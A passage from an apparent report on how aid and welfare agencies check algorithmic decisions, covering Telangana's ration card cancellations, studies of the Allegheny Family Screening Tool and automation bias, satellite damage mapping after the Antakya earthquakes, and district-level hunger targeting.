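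S Q Masood, a social activist in Hyderabad, challenged the food card cancellations in court, and appealed to the Supreme Court of India after the state's High Court dismissed his petition. In *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), two judges ordered the state on 27 April 2022 to conduct a field verification of all the cards it had cancelled under the central government's 2016 directives. According to the order, the petition concerned 1.9 million cards cancelled without giving the holders a hearing. The judges also told the state to consider cardholders' complaints without undue delay and to report any field checks it had made before the cancellations.

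### What the 7.5% measures

The Pulitzer Center investigation gives results up to July 2022, about three months after the order.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled cards covered by the order | about 1,900,000 | |
| Applications for re-verification | 491,899 | 26% of cancelled cards |
| Applications processed | 205,734 | 42% of applications |
| Applications approved | 15,471 | 7.5% of those processed |

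The 7.5% is therefore 15,471 divided by 205,734. Shrivastava (2024) explains in *How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part I)* that the reporters took their error counts from disorganised data presented in courts and the state assembly. Each card serves a family, and the state's 8.99 million cards cover 28.1 million people, or about three per card, according to The Siasat Daily's *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door*. At that rate, the 15,471 approvals may have affected some 48,000 people.

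It is not certain who was in the pool. Telangana Today's *Telangana govt to begin processing of pending ration card applications* (2021) reported that revenue inspectors would verify 497,000 pending applications for new cards, which is close to the 491,899 applications reported a year later. This may be a coincidence, but if the two groups overlap, the 7.5% partly describes people whose cards the state had never cancelled.

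The investigation concludes that the state had wrongly rejected "at least" 7.5% of the cards. The true share could well be higher, because officials rechecking a case could repeat the original mistake or find another reason to refuse, and the cancellation would then count as correct. When Bee showed officials that the car belonged to someone else, they accepted that the system had made an error, but then said that her family's income was too high, which the investigation found to be untrue.

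But the share could also be lower, so "at least" is too strong. Families who knew they were eligible had more reason to apply than someone with a duplicate card or a car, so the error rate may be higher among applicants than among the 1.4 million or so cards for which nobody applied. A family that owned a car in 2016 might also have sold it by 2022, in which case the state could correctly approve the application even though the original cancellation had been correct too.

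It is very uncertain how many people who did not apply had wrongly lost their cards. If 7.5% of all 491,899 applications were valid, the state had wrongly cancelled about 37,000 cards. If the same share held for all 1.9 million cards, the number would be about 143,000. Some eligible families may never have heard of the order, so their failure to apply does not show that the state was right to cancel their cards.

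By July 2022, only 26% of the cancelled cards had led to an application, and the state had processed 42% of the applications. If wrongly excluded families applied and had their applications processed at the same rates as everyone else, the calculation used for the other cases implies that about 11% of them had received a decision. Even if officials had judged every case correctly, the check could not yet have helped the other 89%.

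The state had claimed that Samagra Vedika assigned a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases, and that it had corrected most of these errors. The investigation treats the 7.5% as proof that the error rate was much higher, but the two percentages measure different things. The error rate can be low across all families but high among those who lose their food. In a hypothetical example, the system checks 1,000 families, correctly identifies all 40 car owners and wrongly lists 30 other families as owning cars. It is wrong in only 3% of cases, but 30 of the 70 families it excludes, or 43%, do not own a car.

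Results from pension schemes show how widely such rates can vary. In Haryana, a state in northern India, the chief minister admitted that 44,050 (70%) of 63,353 pensioners removed through a similar family database were eligible, according to The Reporters' Collective. The database had listed thousands of living people as dead, a mistake that is much easier to prove than a wrong estimate of income.

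### A visit before the decision or after it

Visiting only the households that complain looks cheaper because most households never get a visit. If each visit cost $4, like a typical PMT interview, Telangana would have spent $7.6 million visiting all 1.9 million households before cancelling their cards, or about $2 million visiting only the 491,899 that applied.

If 7.5% of the cancellations were wrong, the state would need about 13 visits, or $53, to prevent one wrongful exclusion. Bee and her husband had been entitled to up to 12 kilograms of rice a month at one rupee per kilogram, when the market price was about 40, so the subsidy was worth at most 468 rupees, or just under $6, a month. Preventing one error would cost about as much as nine months of their subsidy, and Bee went without it for more than seven years. If only 1% of the cancellations were wrong, the cost would rise to $400,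 or almost six years of the subsidy. An agency that expects few errors could save money by visiting only the families with the weakest matches.

The timing of a visit also determines who has to wait. If the visit comes before a family's food aid is cancelled, the family keeps receiving it and the government waits for any savings. If the visit comes after cancellation, the family waits without food aid. A new applicant waits without aid in either case, so a slow visit before the first decision can also cause harm.

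Maher Bee applied for a ration card in Telangana in 2018. The state rejected her in 2021 for owning a four-wheeler, although her husband could not drive because polio had paralysed one leg. In November 2023, the High Court found her eligible, but she still had to wait until the state next issued new cards. South First's *CM Revanth Reddy to launch statewide ration card distribution on 14 July* (2025) reports a planned start about 20 months after the ruling.

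A visit before the decision also keeps the burden of proof on the government. Once a family is excluded, it has to prove that it does not own something, often without knowing which record the system has matched. Bismillah Bee needed a local charity's help to find the car's registration number and trace its owner. Rejected applicants in Jordan, like those in Lebanon, are assessed with a secret formula. The Supreme Court's order could have returned the burden of proof to the state by sending officials to every household, but the published counts cover only families that applied.

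Telangana has since put more emphasis on checking before deciding on applications. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* reported in January 2024 that the state was still using the same system, but The Siasat Daily describes teams going door to door to check new applicants' vehicles and electricity bills. These visits can catch a false match before it deprives a family of food, provided the visitor is willing to contradict the system's result.

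That may depend on when the visitor learns the system's result. Someone who rechecks a cancelled card already knows that the system rejected the family, and Telangana's officials had to look up the result even before a first decision. The state could instead have visitors record what they find before showing them the match. Visitors would still need to see the match, because they could miss a car parked elsewhere. They could then ask about the specific registration number, the detail that led Bee's supporters to the real owner.

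## Staff who may overrule a score in Allegheny County

Officials in Telangana could overrule a computer's match, but nobody counted how often they accepted a wrong one. A software fault made such a count possible at a child-welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff were shown wrong risk scores for real families in 2016 and 2017. Researchers later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the staff's decisions. Such field records are rare because it would be unethical to show child-protection staff false scores as an experiment. The office allocates investigations, which families may not want, rather than aid. But like aid workers checking a model's list, its staff see a score, know some things for themselves, and may decide differently.

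### The tool and its fault

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, received 15,768 reports about children in 2017. State law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse. For the other reports, which mostly concern neglect, a hotline worker recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor approves the decision. Staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for these decisions since August 2016. The county Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) and researchers who studied a fault in the tool describe how its first version worked.

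1. The worker took the call, entered everyone in the household and ran the tool with a click.
2. The tool collected more than 100 facts about these people from linked county records, including earlier reports of maltreatment, jail bookings and mental health treatment. It did not use race.
3. For each child, it estimated the chance of placement in foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the chance of another report within two years if it did not.
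4. It turned these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and showed the worker the highest score for any child in the household.
5. If a child's foster care score was 18 or more, the tool displayed a "mandatory screen-in" flag. Despite the name, staff could still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approved.

The tool made many mistakes even when it worked properly. If one child later went into foster care and another did not, it gave the first child the higher risk score about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

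De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that a fault made some queries to the county's database wrongly return zero, so a family with several earlier reports could look as if it had none. Most scores were close to the correct ones, but some were more than 12 points too low. Staff saw only the score, not the facts behind it, but they could open the original records, which were correct.

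### How often staff followed a wrong score

De-Arteaga and colleagues used reports from January 2015 to December 2017, a period that began 19 months before the tool was introduced and ended 17 months after. They removed cases without a score and cases in which staff had no choice, such as those the law required them to investigate, which left 11,802 reports. For each one, they calculated the score the model would have given with the correct data.

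| Reports | Share that staff investigated |
|---|---|
| All those the tool flagged | 66% |
| Those it flagged only because of wrong data | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |
| Those that deserved a flag, before the tool | 58% |
| Those that deserved a flag, with the tool | 71% |

Staff did not follow the tool blindly. They overruled 43% of the wrong flags, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. But they also overruled 34% of all flags, so much of this was ordinary disagreement with the tool rather than detection of a fault. The 34% includes the wrong flags, so the difference in override rates between wrong and correct flags is somewhat larger than nine points. If a fifth of the flags had been wrong, for example, staff would have investigated 68% of the correctly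 flagged families and 57% of the wrongly flagged ones, a difference of 11 points. Staff still investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged families, though some may have needed an investigation for reasons that came up in the call.

Staff did better when the score was too low. They investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15 about twice as often when the score should have been higher. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others they visited in that range. This suggests staff had noticed real problems. When the score was too high, staff corrected for it only in the highest range.

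For an aid agency, a score that understates need is a more serious mistake than one that overstates it, because it can exclude a family. In Allegheny County, staff had already learned of a family with an understated score through a phone call, but an aid worker who reads only the names a model has selected would never see such a family.

The study may make the staff look better than they were, because the researchers calculated the correct scores later, from records that had sometimes changed, for instance because the county had identified a different person as the perpetrator. An investigation could lead to such a change and raise the recalculated score. Staff would then seem to have spotted an error, even though the low score they saw was correct at the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the false zeros.

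The fault mostly hid facts about families with long records, and calls about such families may have sounded more alarming anyway. So a worker could have made the right decision without noticing anything odd about the score.

The study also covers only errors caused by wrong data, which staff could correct from the file. It does not show whether staff could recognise a wrong score when the data were correct, or whether the county should have been predicting foster care at all.

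### Who corrected whom?

A second group of researchers studied how staff affected the racial gap in investigations. In April 2022, the county told them that their data had sometimes confused one child with another. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) therefore repeated all the calculations with a corrected file in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The table gives the new figures for reports in which staff had a choice.

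| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The gap was 10.8 points smaller when staff used the tool than it would have been with the tool alone, nearly the same as the 11-point difference in the first analysis. But the last row describes a rule that the county never used. Under that rule, the county would have investigated every child whom the tool rated as high risk, or about 59% of Black and white children, while staff investigated about 47%. Some of the extra gap may come from investigating more families.

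The finding on accuracy did change. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right 51.0% of the time, and staff who used it were right 46.5% of the time. With the corrected data, the tool was right 48.4% of the time and staff 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate, and they note that staff were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

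Both studies concern the first version of the tool, which the county replaced in November 2018. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses a longer record of 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 and compares the decisions staff made with the tool to those they had made without it. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. For reports with the same risk score and similar circumstances, it reduced the gap from 6.4 points to about 3.3. The overall gap widened again in later years, but the improvement among the highest-risk reports lasted.

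These results don't contradict Stapleton and colleagues, because the two studies make different comparisons. Staff may have made fairer decisions than the tool would have alone, while the tool also made staff's decisions fairer than before. But the later study complicates the case for giving reviewers more freedom. The gap shrank most among the highest-risk reports, where the tool made an investigation the default and staff needed approval to refuse one. In that group, staff also turned away fewer children who went into foster care within six months, but they investigated more families whose children did not go into care.

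Two of the three researchers built the tool, and they disclose an interest in a data consultancy. Because the study compares different periods, other changes in the county could also have contributed to the fall in unnecessary investigations. However, the researchers found no similar fall among abuse reports, which the tool did not affect.

Overruling the tool also affects only one report. The tool would still use the same facts to score the family the next time someone called. *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (HRDAG, 2023), about an audit by a human rights data group and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), criticises some of these facts for "casting permanent suspicion" on families. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* argues that such design choices can amount to policy decisions. As with the old cars in Jordan, fixing a poor indicator requires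 a change to the formula, which a hotline worker has no power to make.

The county still describes the tool as an aid to staff on its own page, Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies all analyse past decisions. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county, covering 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five staff met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of foster care. They could ignore the score, and high scores carried no default decision.

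Children from families in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small average change that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Staff carried out the same number of investigations but chose better which families to investigate. They did not investigate more of the families with high scores. Their meeting notes suggest that they chose better because the score already summarised the family's history, so they spent more of the discussion on what had recently changed at home.

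The tool did not use the current allegation, an important piece of information that staff had heard read aloud before they looked at the score. Staff also knew what the tool was meant to predict and which kinds of data it used. Even among children with the top score, the tool predicted that only 48% would go into foster care within two years, so a team that overruled a high score was often siding with the more likely outcome, that the child would not be placed in care.

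The trial shows that a score can help staff, but it did not directly test whether staff can correct a score. That would have required using the tool alone to make decisions about some families, which was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills estimate from the data that such decisions would probably have been worse, but this estimate rests on simulation.

### The evidence for automation bias

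Many experiments elsewhere are less encouraging. Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or miss a problem that the computer did not point out. People can also ignore a tool after seeing it fail, which researchers call algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues found neither extreme in Allegheny County.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. It argues that these policies rely on people to catch errors, though people have not shown that they can. Human review can do harm because it gives an agency "a false sense of security" about a faulty tool and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility. The article recommends that institutions, not individual reviewers, bear the main burden of oversight. The wrong scores in Allegheny County partly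 support this view, since staff worked around many of them one report at a time while the fault kept producing more.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update in which AI agents find and read the studies, puts the difference at 0.35. This newer figure needs some caution because people had little part in checking the agents' work.

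The average matters less for aid agencies than another finding by Vaccaro and colleagues. Combining people and AI improved on both when people were better at the task, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better. The Bangladesh study fits this pattern, since swapping in choices from the less accurate community meetings did not improve the phone model's list. A reviewer who is less accurate than the model on most households will probably do harm by changing many decisions, but may still help with a few cases where they have better information.

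Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals notice discrimination by an AI system. They asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from a system programmed to be either fair or discriminatory. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether the system was fair or discriminatory. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), which described the results, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

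These professionals followed the computer's advice 55% of the time, less often than the hotline staff in Allegheny County, who accepted 66% of flags. But the professionals followed fair and unfair advice equally often, while the hotline staff were less likely to follow a wrong flag than other flags. The share of advice that people accept is therefore a poor measure of how well they review it.

Discrimination may also be harder to spot than a false zero. Favouring one qualified applicant over another can look reasonable in a single case, and the bias appears only across many decisions. An aid worker who reads files one at a time could likewise miss that a formula excludes most elderly couples, although a count by age would show it.

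University of Washington researchers found a similar problem in simulated hiring decisions. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Participants tended to favour whichever race the recommendations favoured. The sample was 528 people, according to a vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *The Overreliance Trap*. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little reason in any single case to think the AI was wrong.

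### What a distant reviewer would need

The good results come from staff who had information besides the score, time to read it and permission to act on it. Suppose, for comparison, that an aid agency gives two people in a regional office 5,000 names with scores and two weeks to check them.

The hotline staff had heard the call and could open the family's original records, but the aid workers might have only the registration file the model used to calculate the score. They could spot two entries that contradict each other, such as a household size of one and three children, but not a hardship that the file omits. A reviewer needs at least one other source, such as a phone call to the household, the text of its appeal or a note from a field visitor.

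Time is an even greater obstacle. A typical report in Allegheny County took staff 30 to 60 minutes, including the call, and the county had 23 screening positions. If the two aid workers each spend seven hours a day on the list, they have 140 hours in total, or 1.7 minutes per name. Giving each name half an hour would require 36 people. At half an hour each, the 144,000 claims in Lebanon in 2023–24 would have taken 72,000 hours, or about 40 people working for a year. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure made people rely more on a computer's advice, so a hurried review may take longer than using the model alone without improving the result.

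With the same 140 hours, the two workers could instead read between 140 and 280 files properly, about 3% to 6% of the list. This would help only if the agency chose the right files. It could start with excluded households whose records conflict, whose data is old or who match a type the formula is known to miss. The agency should also run automatic checks for faults that affect thousands of files, such as a sudden rise in the number of zeros, because these are almost impossible to detect by reading one file at a time.

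Hotline staff also had the authority to overrule a score. They agreed with only 61% of the flags between December 2016 and November 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). In Telangana, by contrast, officials had to justify overruling the system but not accepting its decision. Even an aid worker with full authority could not restore a family to the programme if the agency had kept no places in reserve, as in Lebanon in 2026.

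The default in Allegheny County made it harder for staff to overrule a score, but it seems to have helped them catch serious cases they had previously missed, so more authority to overrule is not always better. An aid agency could use a similar default to protect households from wrongful exclusion by requiring a second person's approval to drop a family that the model ranks among the poorest, while letting one reviewer restore a family for a documented reason.

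The role of feedback is less clear. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that hotline staff did not normally learn what happened to a child after their decision, yet staff handled many of the wrong scores well. They may have relied on experience from before the tool existed, when they had to interpret the records themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Aid workers who have only reviewed a model's scores would be in the same position.

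Practice alone may not teach staff to disregard poor recommendations. In an opinion article for The Parliament Magazine, a group of researchers report an experiment in which people did not learn to do so, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. The article doesn't give the sample size, so it's hard to judge how strong the evidence is. At an aid agency, a wrongly excluded family also usually disappears from the data, so the reviewer never hears about the mistake. An independent survey of need could reveal it, but too late to help that family.

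Reviewers should also give feedback to the people who maintain the model. Allegheny County added a way for staff to report scores that look wrong. If ten aid workers each correct the same mistake without reporting it, the agency may never learn that the formula is causing it.

Before an agency relies on reviewers, it can test whether they catch errors. It could give them a training exercise that includes old files in which a home visit has already established the facts, with wrong scores on some of those files. No family would lose aid, and the agency could compare how often reviewers accept wrong scores and correct ones. If the two rates are the same, adding more reviewers of the same kind would not solve the problem.

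## Residents' judgement of satellite damage maps in Antakya

Twenty-four residents of Antakya, a city in southern Türkiye, considered in November 2024 whether aid agencies should use Automated Damage Assessment (ADA), a Red Cross AI model that estimates from satellite images which buildings a disaster has damaged. The residents had lived through the earthquakes of February 2023, and nearly all of them favoured using the tool. But when the Netherlands Red Cross mapped Antakya automatically after those earthquakes, it found only 59% of the damage that government inspectors recorded on the ground.

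### How the tool classifies a building

*Multi-Hazard and Spatial Transferability of a CNN for Automated Building Damage Assessment* (Valentijn, Margutti and colleagues, 2020) describes the model that 510, an initiative of the Netherlands Red Cross, developed for this work. The model produces a map in four steps.

1. The agency obtains satellite images of the area from before and after the disaster.
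2. It marks each building's outline, or footprint, using open map data. If there is none, another model first has to find the buildings.
3. For each building, a neural network extracts visual features from the two images separately and then combines them.
4. The network assigns the building to one of four classes: no damage, minor damage, major damage or destroyed.

The network learns from buildings that people have labelled from satellite images. It therefore learns to identify damage that a person can see from above, and no amount of such training would teach it to find a crack in a cellar wall.

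The model's main advantage is speed. A person labels fewer than 100 buildings an hour, while the model can deliver a map within a few hours of images becoming available. Valentijn and colleagues expect it to be most useful from one to seven days after a disaster, before field surveys are ready. They tested it on 13 disasters, none of them earthquakes. It often did well without any labelled buildings from the disaster being mapped, though results varied widely. In the earlier studies they review, models for earthquakes had the lowest accuracy, at 78–89%, compared with 96% for a tsunami and 97% for a hurricane, although those studies also differed in other ways.

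Agencies combine satellite damage maps with population data to decide where to send rescue teams, shelter and assessors. WFP has a similar tool that uses radar, which works through cloud and at night. After an earthquake in Colombia in August 2026, it classed 8,918 of 81,266 buildings in Pereira as damaged. If an agency starts with the districts with the most flagged buildings, people in a district where the model has missed much of the damage will wait longer for help.

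### What the view from above misses

An earthquake can crack a building's columns and leave its roof in place. Satellite images show mainly the roof, whereas an inspector compares the whole building with its earlier condition and decides whether people can still use it. In *HASTE*, Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) describe a damage-mapping platform built at Microsoft and acknowledge that it does not count interior damage under an intact roof. The map could therefore show a home as undamaged while the family who lives there is sleeping outside.

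Models also miss buildings that have collapsed completely, which should be the easiest to spot. Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025), in *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage*, studied two other models after the 2023 earthquakes, one from Microsoft and one from Google and WFP. They reviewed images of 50 hospitals, dialysis centres and pharmacies and found damage errors at 11. Six of these appeared completely destroyed, but one or both models had not classed them as damaged. Robinson and colleagues explain that part of the problem is that their method counts only damage inside a building's outline, so it ignores rubble that has fallen outside.

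Wrong building outlines cause further errors. At 13 of the 50 facilities, the Microsoft model's data had merged several buildings into one outline. Ramachandran and colleagues counted an outline as damaged if the model marked more than 40% of it as damaged. If four shops of equal size share an outline and one is destroyed, the damaged share is 25%, so all four count as undamaged.

Building outlines can also be misaligned with the satellite image. In İslahiye, another Turkish town hit by the 2023 earthquakes, they were off by up to five metres, according to *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026). With an error that large, half of the pixels inside the outline of a ten-metre-wide house could belong to the street or the house next door. The same paper examines models that base their estimate for a building partly on its neighbours.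 That approach is risky in a town like İslahiye, where 75 of the 176 damaged or destroyed buildings stood among intact ones.

After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, cloud prevented Robinson and colleagues from assessing 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings in their satellite images of the Black River area. They marked these buildings as unknown. An agency that treats "unknown" as "undamaged" would leave out more than half of the area's buildings without checking them.

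Even a perfect damage map would not show who most needs aid, since the people an earthquake hits hardest may not be the poorest. A tenant in an undamaged flat may have lost the job that paid the rent, and the agency would learn this only by asking the household.

### The workshops in Antakya

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, ran the workshops to test a "community trustmark" for AI tools. The trustmark, described in Nesta's *How to manage AI risks*, combines a technical review of the tool, an assessment of whether the organisation can use it responsibly, and the views of people it could affect. Nesta wanted to know whether residents could discuss such a tool meaningfully and whether their advice would help an agency decide whether to adopt it.

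Nesta and a local facilitator held two workshops with the 24 residents. Nesta describes the group as diverse but does not explain how it recruited its members, so it is unclear whom they represented. The method drew on deliberative polling, in which people learn about a subject and discuss it before giving their opinions. Short animations explained how people currently assess damage, what AI is, how ADA works, where it goes wrong and what could make it safer. Between the animations, participants talked about their experience of the earthquake, asked experts questions and answered polls.

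The residents discussed faster and safer assessments as benefits. They also discussed the risk that damage would be underestimated, which could lead to unfair distribution of aid. At the end, 22 of the 24 (92%) were positive about using the tool in future disasters in their area. Even if Nesta had drawn them at random, the true share among all residents could be between about 74% and 98%.

The participants compared ADA with the assessments they knew. Some pointed out that the people who inspect buildings after an earthquake are often local and badly affected themselves, which could make their judgement less reliable. This is a reasonable argument for a second source of information, but it does not show that the satellite map is more accurate.

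Participants' support was conditional. When asked which safeguards agencies should introduce first, they ranked staff training first, continuous monitoring of the tool's effects second, and checking the results third. They also wanted to be consulted, with 92% saying it was important that aid workers involve people like them in the decision.

Nesta turned the results into a prototype label for ADA. The label summarises which risks residents found acceptable and which safeguards they wanted, and recommends whether agencies should use the tool in southern Türkiye. It also includes a technical evaluation, but the Red Cross evaluated its own tool, which makes the label less independent as an assessment.

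Nesta does not report any changes that the Red Cross made to ADA or its use as a result of the workshops. The aid workers Nesta spoke to agreed that accountability to communities was important, but could not see their organisations adopting a trustmark unless donors strongly endorsed it or large agencies tried it first. Nesta then took the idea to British public services. In *Successfully embedding AI in public services will require public oversight*, it announced tests on one tool used by central government and another made for local authorities. In this version, an independent expert reviews the risks before the public sessions. The videos are also checked for accuracy and balance, which matters because participants learn most of what they know about a tool from the organiser.

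The Antakya workshops support a limited version of Nesta's conclusion that its method works, since people without technical training discussed the tool's risks and chose between safeguards. Nesta asked them whether agencies should use the tool, but it describes no exercise in which they looked for mistakes on the map of their own city, although residents would know of some damaged buildings that no satellite could identify. Judged the same way as the other checks, the workshops could not correct any wrongly classified buildings, because none reached a reviewer.

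The two tasks are still connected, because whether a tool's errors are acceptable depends partly on how many it makes. Someone who accepts a tool that misses one damaged building in twenty might well object to one that misses eight in twenty. Nesta does not say whether participants heard how much damage the Red Cross's map had missed in Antakya.

### What inspectors found on the ground

The 59% comes from *Complementarity of Field and Remote Sensing Based Damage Assessments* (Buznego Puerto, van den Homberg and colleagues, 2024), which compared the Netherlands Red Cross's automated assessment with on-site inspections by Türkiye's Ministry of Environment, Urbanisation and Climate Change. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 510 model, so they had little reason to understate its performance.

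People who read satellite images by eye found 24% more damage than the automated model. The model found 59% as much damage as the inspectors recorded, and the human readers found about 73%. The comparison between the model and the readers is not quite fair, because the model used images from February 2023 and the readers used images from April. The University of Twente's *Validation of image-based earthquake damage maps* mentions aftershocks that caused further collapse, which may account for some of the difference.

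If the 59% comes from comparing total amounts of damage, the model may have found fewer than 59% of the damaged buildings, because some of the buildings it flagged may have been undamaged.

Few other studies make this comparison. For each place, the table shows what the researchers compared the map with and the map's recall, which is the share of damaged buildings it identified.

| Map | Compared with | Recall |
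|---|---|---|
| Antakya, Netherlands Red Cross | Ministry's inspections | 59% of recorded damage |
| Dialysis centres in three Turkish cities, Microsoft model | Reports from the ground | 0 of 4 |
| The same centres, Google and WFP model | Reports from the ground | 1 of 4 |
| Rolling Fork, United States, after a tornado | Field survey | 80% |
| Black River, Jamaica, after a hurricane | People reading images | 96% |
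| Montego Bay, Jamaica, after a hurricane | People reading images | 86% |

Robinson and colleagues point out that their tests measure agreement with an expert's reading of the image, except where field data exist, as at Rolling Fork. If a roof hides the damage from both the model and the expert, the building counts as correctly classified, so the two Jamaican figures are not evidence that the maps found most of the damage.

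Ramachandran and colleagues give a combined recall of 43% for both Turkish models. Robinson and colleagues cite this as a comparison with ground truth, but the researchers had ground reports only for the 13 dialysis centres and judged damage to the 25 hospitals from satellite images. The Microsoft model found all three hospitals they judged damaged, and the other model found two. Both models did much worse on the dialysis centres, which may have been harder to classify because they are smaller and closer to other buildings. Only four of the centres were damaged, far too few to give a reliable rate.

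The models did better at finding badly hit neighbourhoods. Ramachandran and colleagues divided the cities into cells of an eighth of a square kilometre and treated every facility in the worst quarter of cells as likely damaged. The Microsoft model then found five of the seven damaged hospitals and dialysis centres instead of three, and the other model found four. Among the 31 undamaged facilities, false alarms rose from two to four for the Microsoft model and from one to five for the other. Finding more of the damaged facilities would be worth the extra false alarms for an agency deciding where to send inspectors first, but this method would be a poor basis for deciding which families get money to rebuild.

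British earthquake engineers were similarly cautious in *The EEFIT Remote Sensing Reconnaissance Mission for the February 2023 Turkey Earthquakes*. They found that satellite damage maps of the disaster disagreed with one another and that establishing how accurate each one was would take far more ground data.

The Turkish results also don't show how well the maps identify each class of damage. The 59% covers all damage together, and Ramachandran and colleagues divided buildings only into damaged and undamaged. ADA has four classes, and the differences matter to residents. A family whose home has collapsed needs somewhere to live, while a family with minor damage may need materials and an engineer's opinion on whether it is safe to go back. Valentijn and colleagues note that most earlier models separated only destroyed buildings from all others, because other levels of damage are hard to distinguish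 from above. The University of Twente reports that detailed ground data for the city of Kahramanmaraş are now available, which should make a test by class possible.

Overall accuracy cannot replace such a test. In İslahiye, 2,320 of the 2,496 buildings in the test data were intact. A model that labelled every building intact would be 93% accurate and would miss all 176 that were damaged or destroyed.

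### Where to send the inspectors

Aid workers often insist on ground checks. *Why human touch remains key to crisis response* (Qehaja and Ramiah, 2025), an opinion article by two UN Development Programme staff members, calls it "indispensable" to verify digital findings through local knowledge. This is testimony from experienced people rather than a measurement, but the figures from Antakya support the need for inspections. The figures also suggest that the choice of buildings to inspect matters a great deal.

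Suppose 400 of 1,000 buildings are damaged and a map correctly flags 236 of them, a recall of 59%, with no false alarms. Inspectors who visit only the flagged buildings will find damage in every one and may conclude that the map is excellent, without finding the 164 damaged buildings it missed. Visiting a random 100 of the 764 unflagged buildings would reveal about 21 that are damaged. Visiting 250 buildings chosen at random from the whole town would turn up about 100 damaged ones, enough to estimate the map's recall to within about ten percentage points.

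Having an analyst recheck the image costs less than these visits but can't replace them. UN Global Pulse's *AI from Google Research and UN boosts humanitarian disaster response* describes a system, developed by Google with the UN, in which an analyst corrects the model's output before aid agencies receive it. The analyst can add a collapsed building that the model missed, but has the same overhead view as the model. In Antakya, even the people who examined the later images found only about three quarters of the damage that inspectors recorded.

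Inspections can take weeks or months, inspectors may be unable to reach a place safely, and the quality of field surveys varies. Residents could help by reporting damaged buildings that the map shows as intact, so that inspectors visit those first. Residents know about the cracks in their own stairwells, and an inspector can check a report in a single visit. The agency would still need to inspect some buildings at random, because nobody may be left to report damage where the residents have died or moved away.

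## Analysts' consensus and model forecasts in choosing hungry districts

Agencies responding to hunger usually choose districts before they choose households. A mistake at this stage leaves out everyone in a district, and the household-level checks described so far cannot repair it, because nobody holds a ranking meeting or hears appeals where there is no programme. Suppose an agency works in districts that are home to 80% of a country's hungry people and selects 60% of the hungry households there. It reaches 48% of the hungry, and even a perfect appeals process would raise that only to 80%. (These numbers are invented.)

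*Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could identify the poorest of Sri Lanka's 13,985 smallest administrative divisions. The best models identified 83% of the poorest quarter, as measured by an index of household assets from the 2012 census, compared with 45% for a ranking by night-time lights. At 83%, the models would still miss about 600 of the 3,500 poorest divisions. The true number could be higher, because the researchers could not rule out that some test data had leaked into the training data.

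The index was also an imperfect target. Only 17 of the 25 larger administrative areas with the highest consumption poverty were among the 25 poorest by assets. Prediction errors were 10.8% higher in divisions that differed economically from their neighbours, such as a poor village among richer ones. Residents' knowledge might help most in such places, though the study did not test this.

Hunger can spread much faster than poverty after a failed harvest or a jump in prices, so agencies also need forecasts.

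### WFP's HungerMap Live

HungerMap Live is WFP's public platform for monitoring hunger. To build the first version, launched in January 2020, WFP trained machine-learning models on data from 63 countries over 14 years. The models used population density, night-time lights, rainfall, vegetation, conflict, market prices, economic indicators and undernourishment to estimate hunger in countries without enough data, but they had limited ability to predict future crises.

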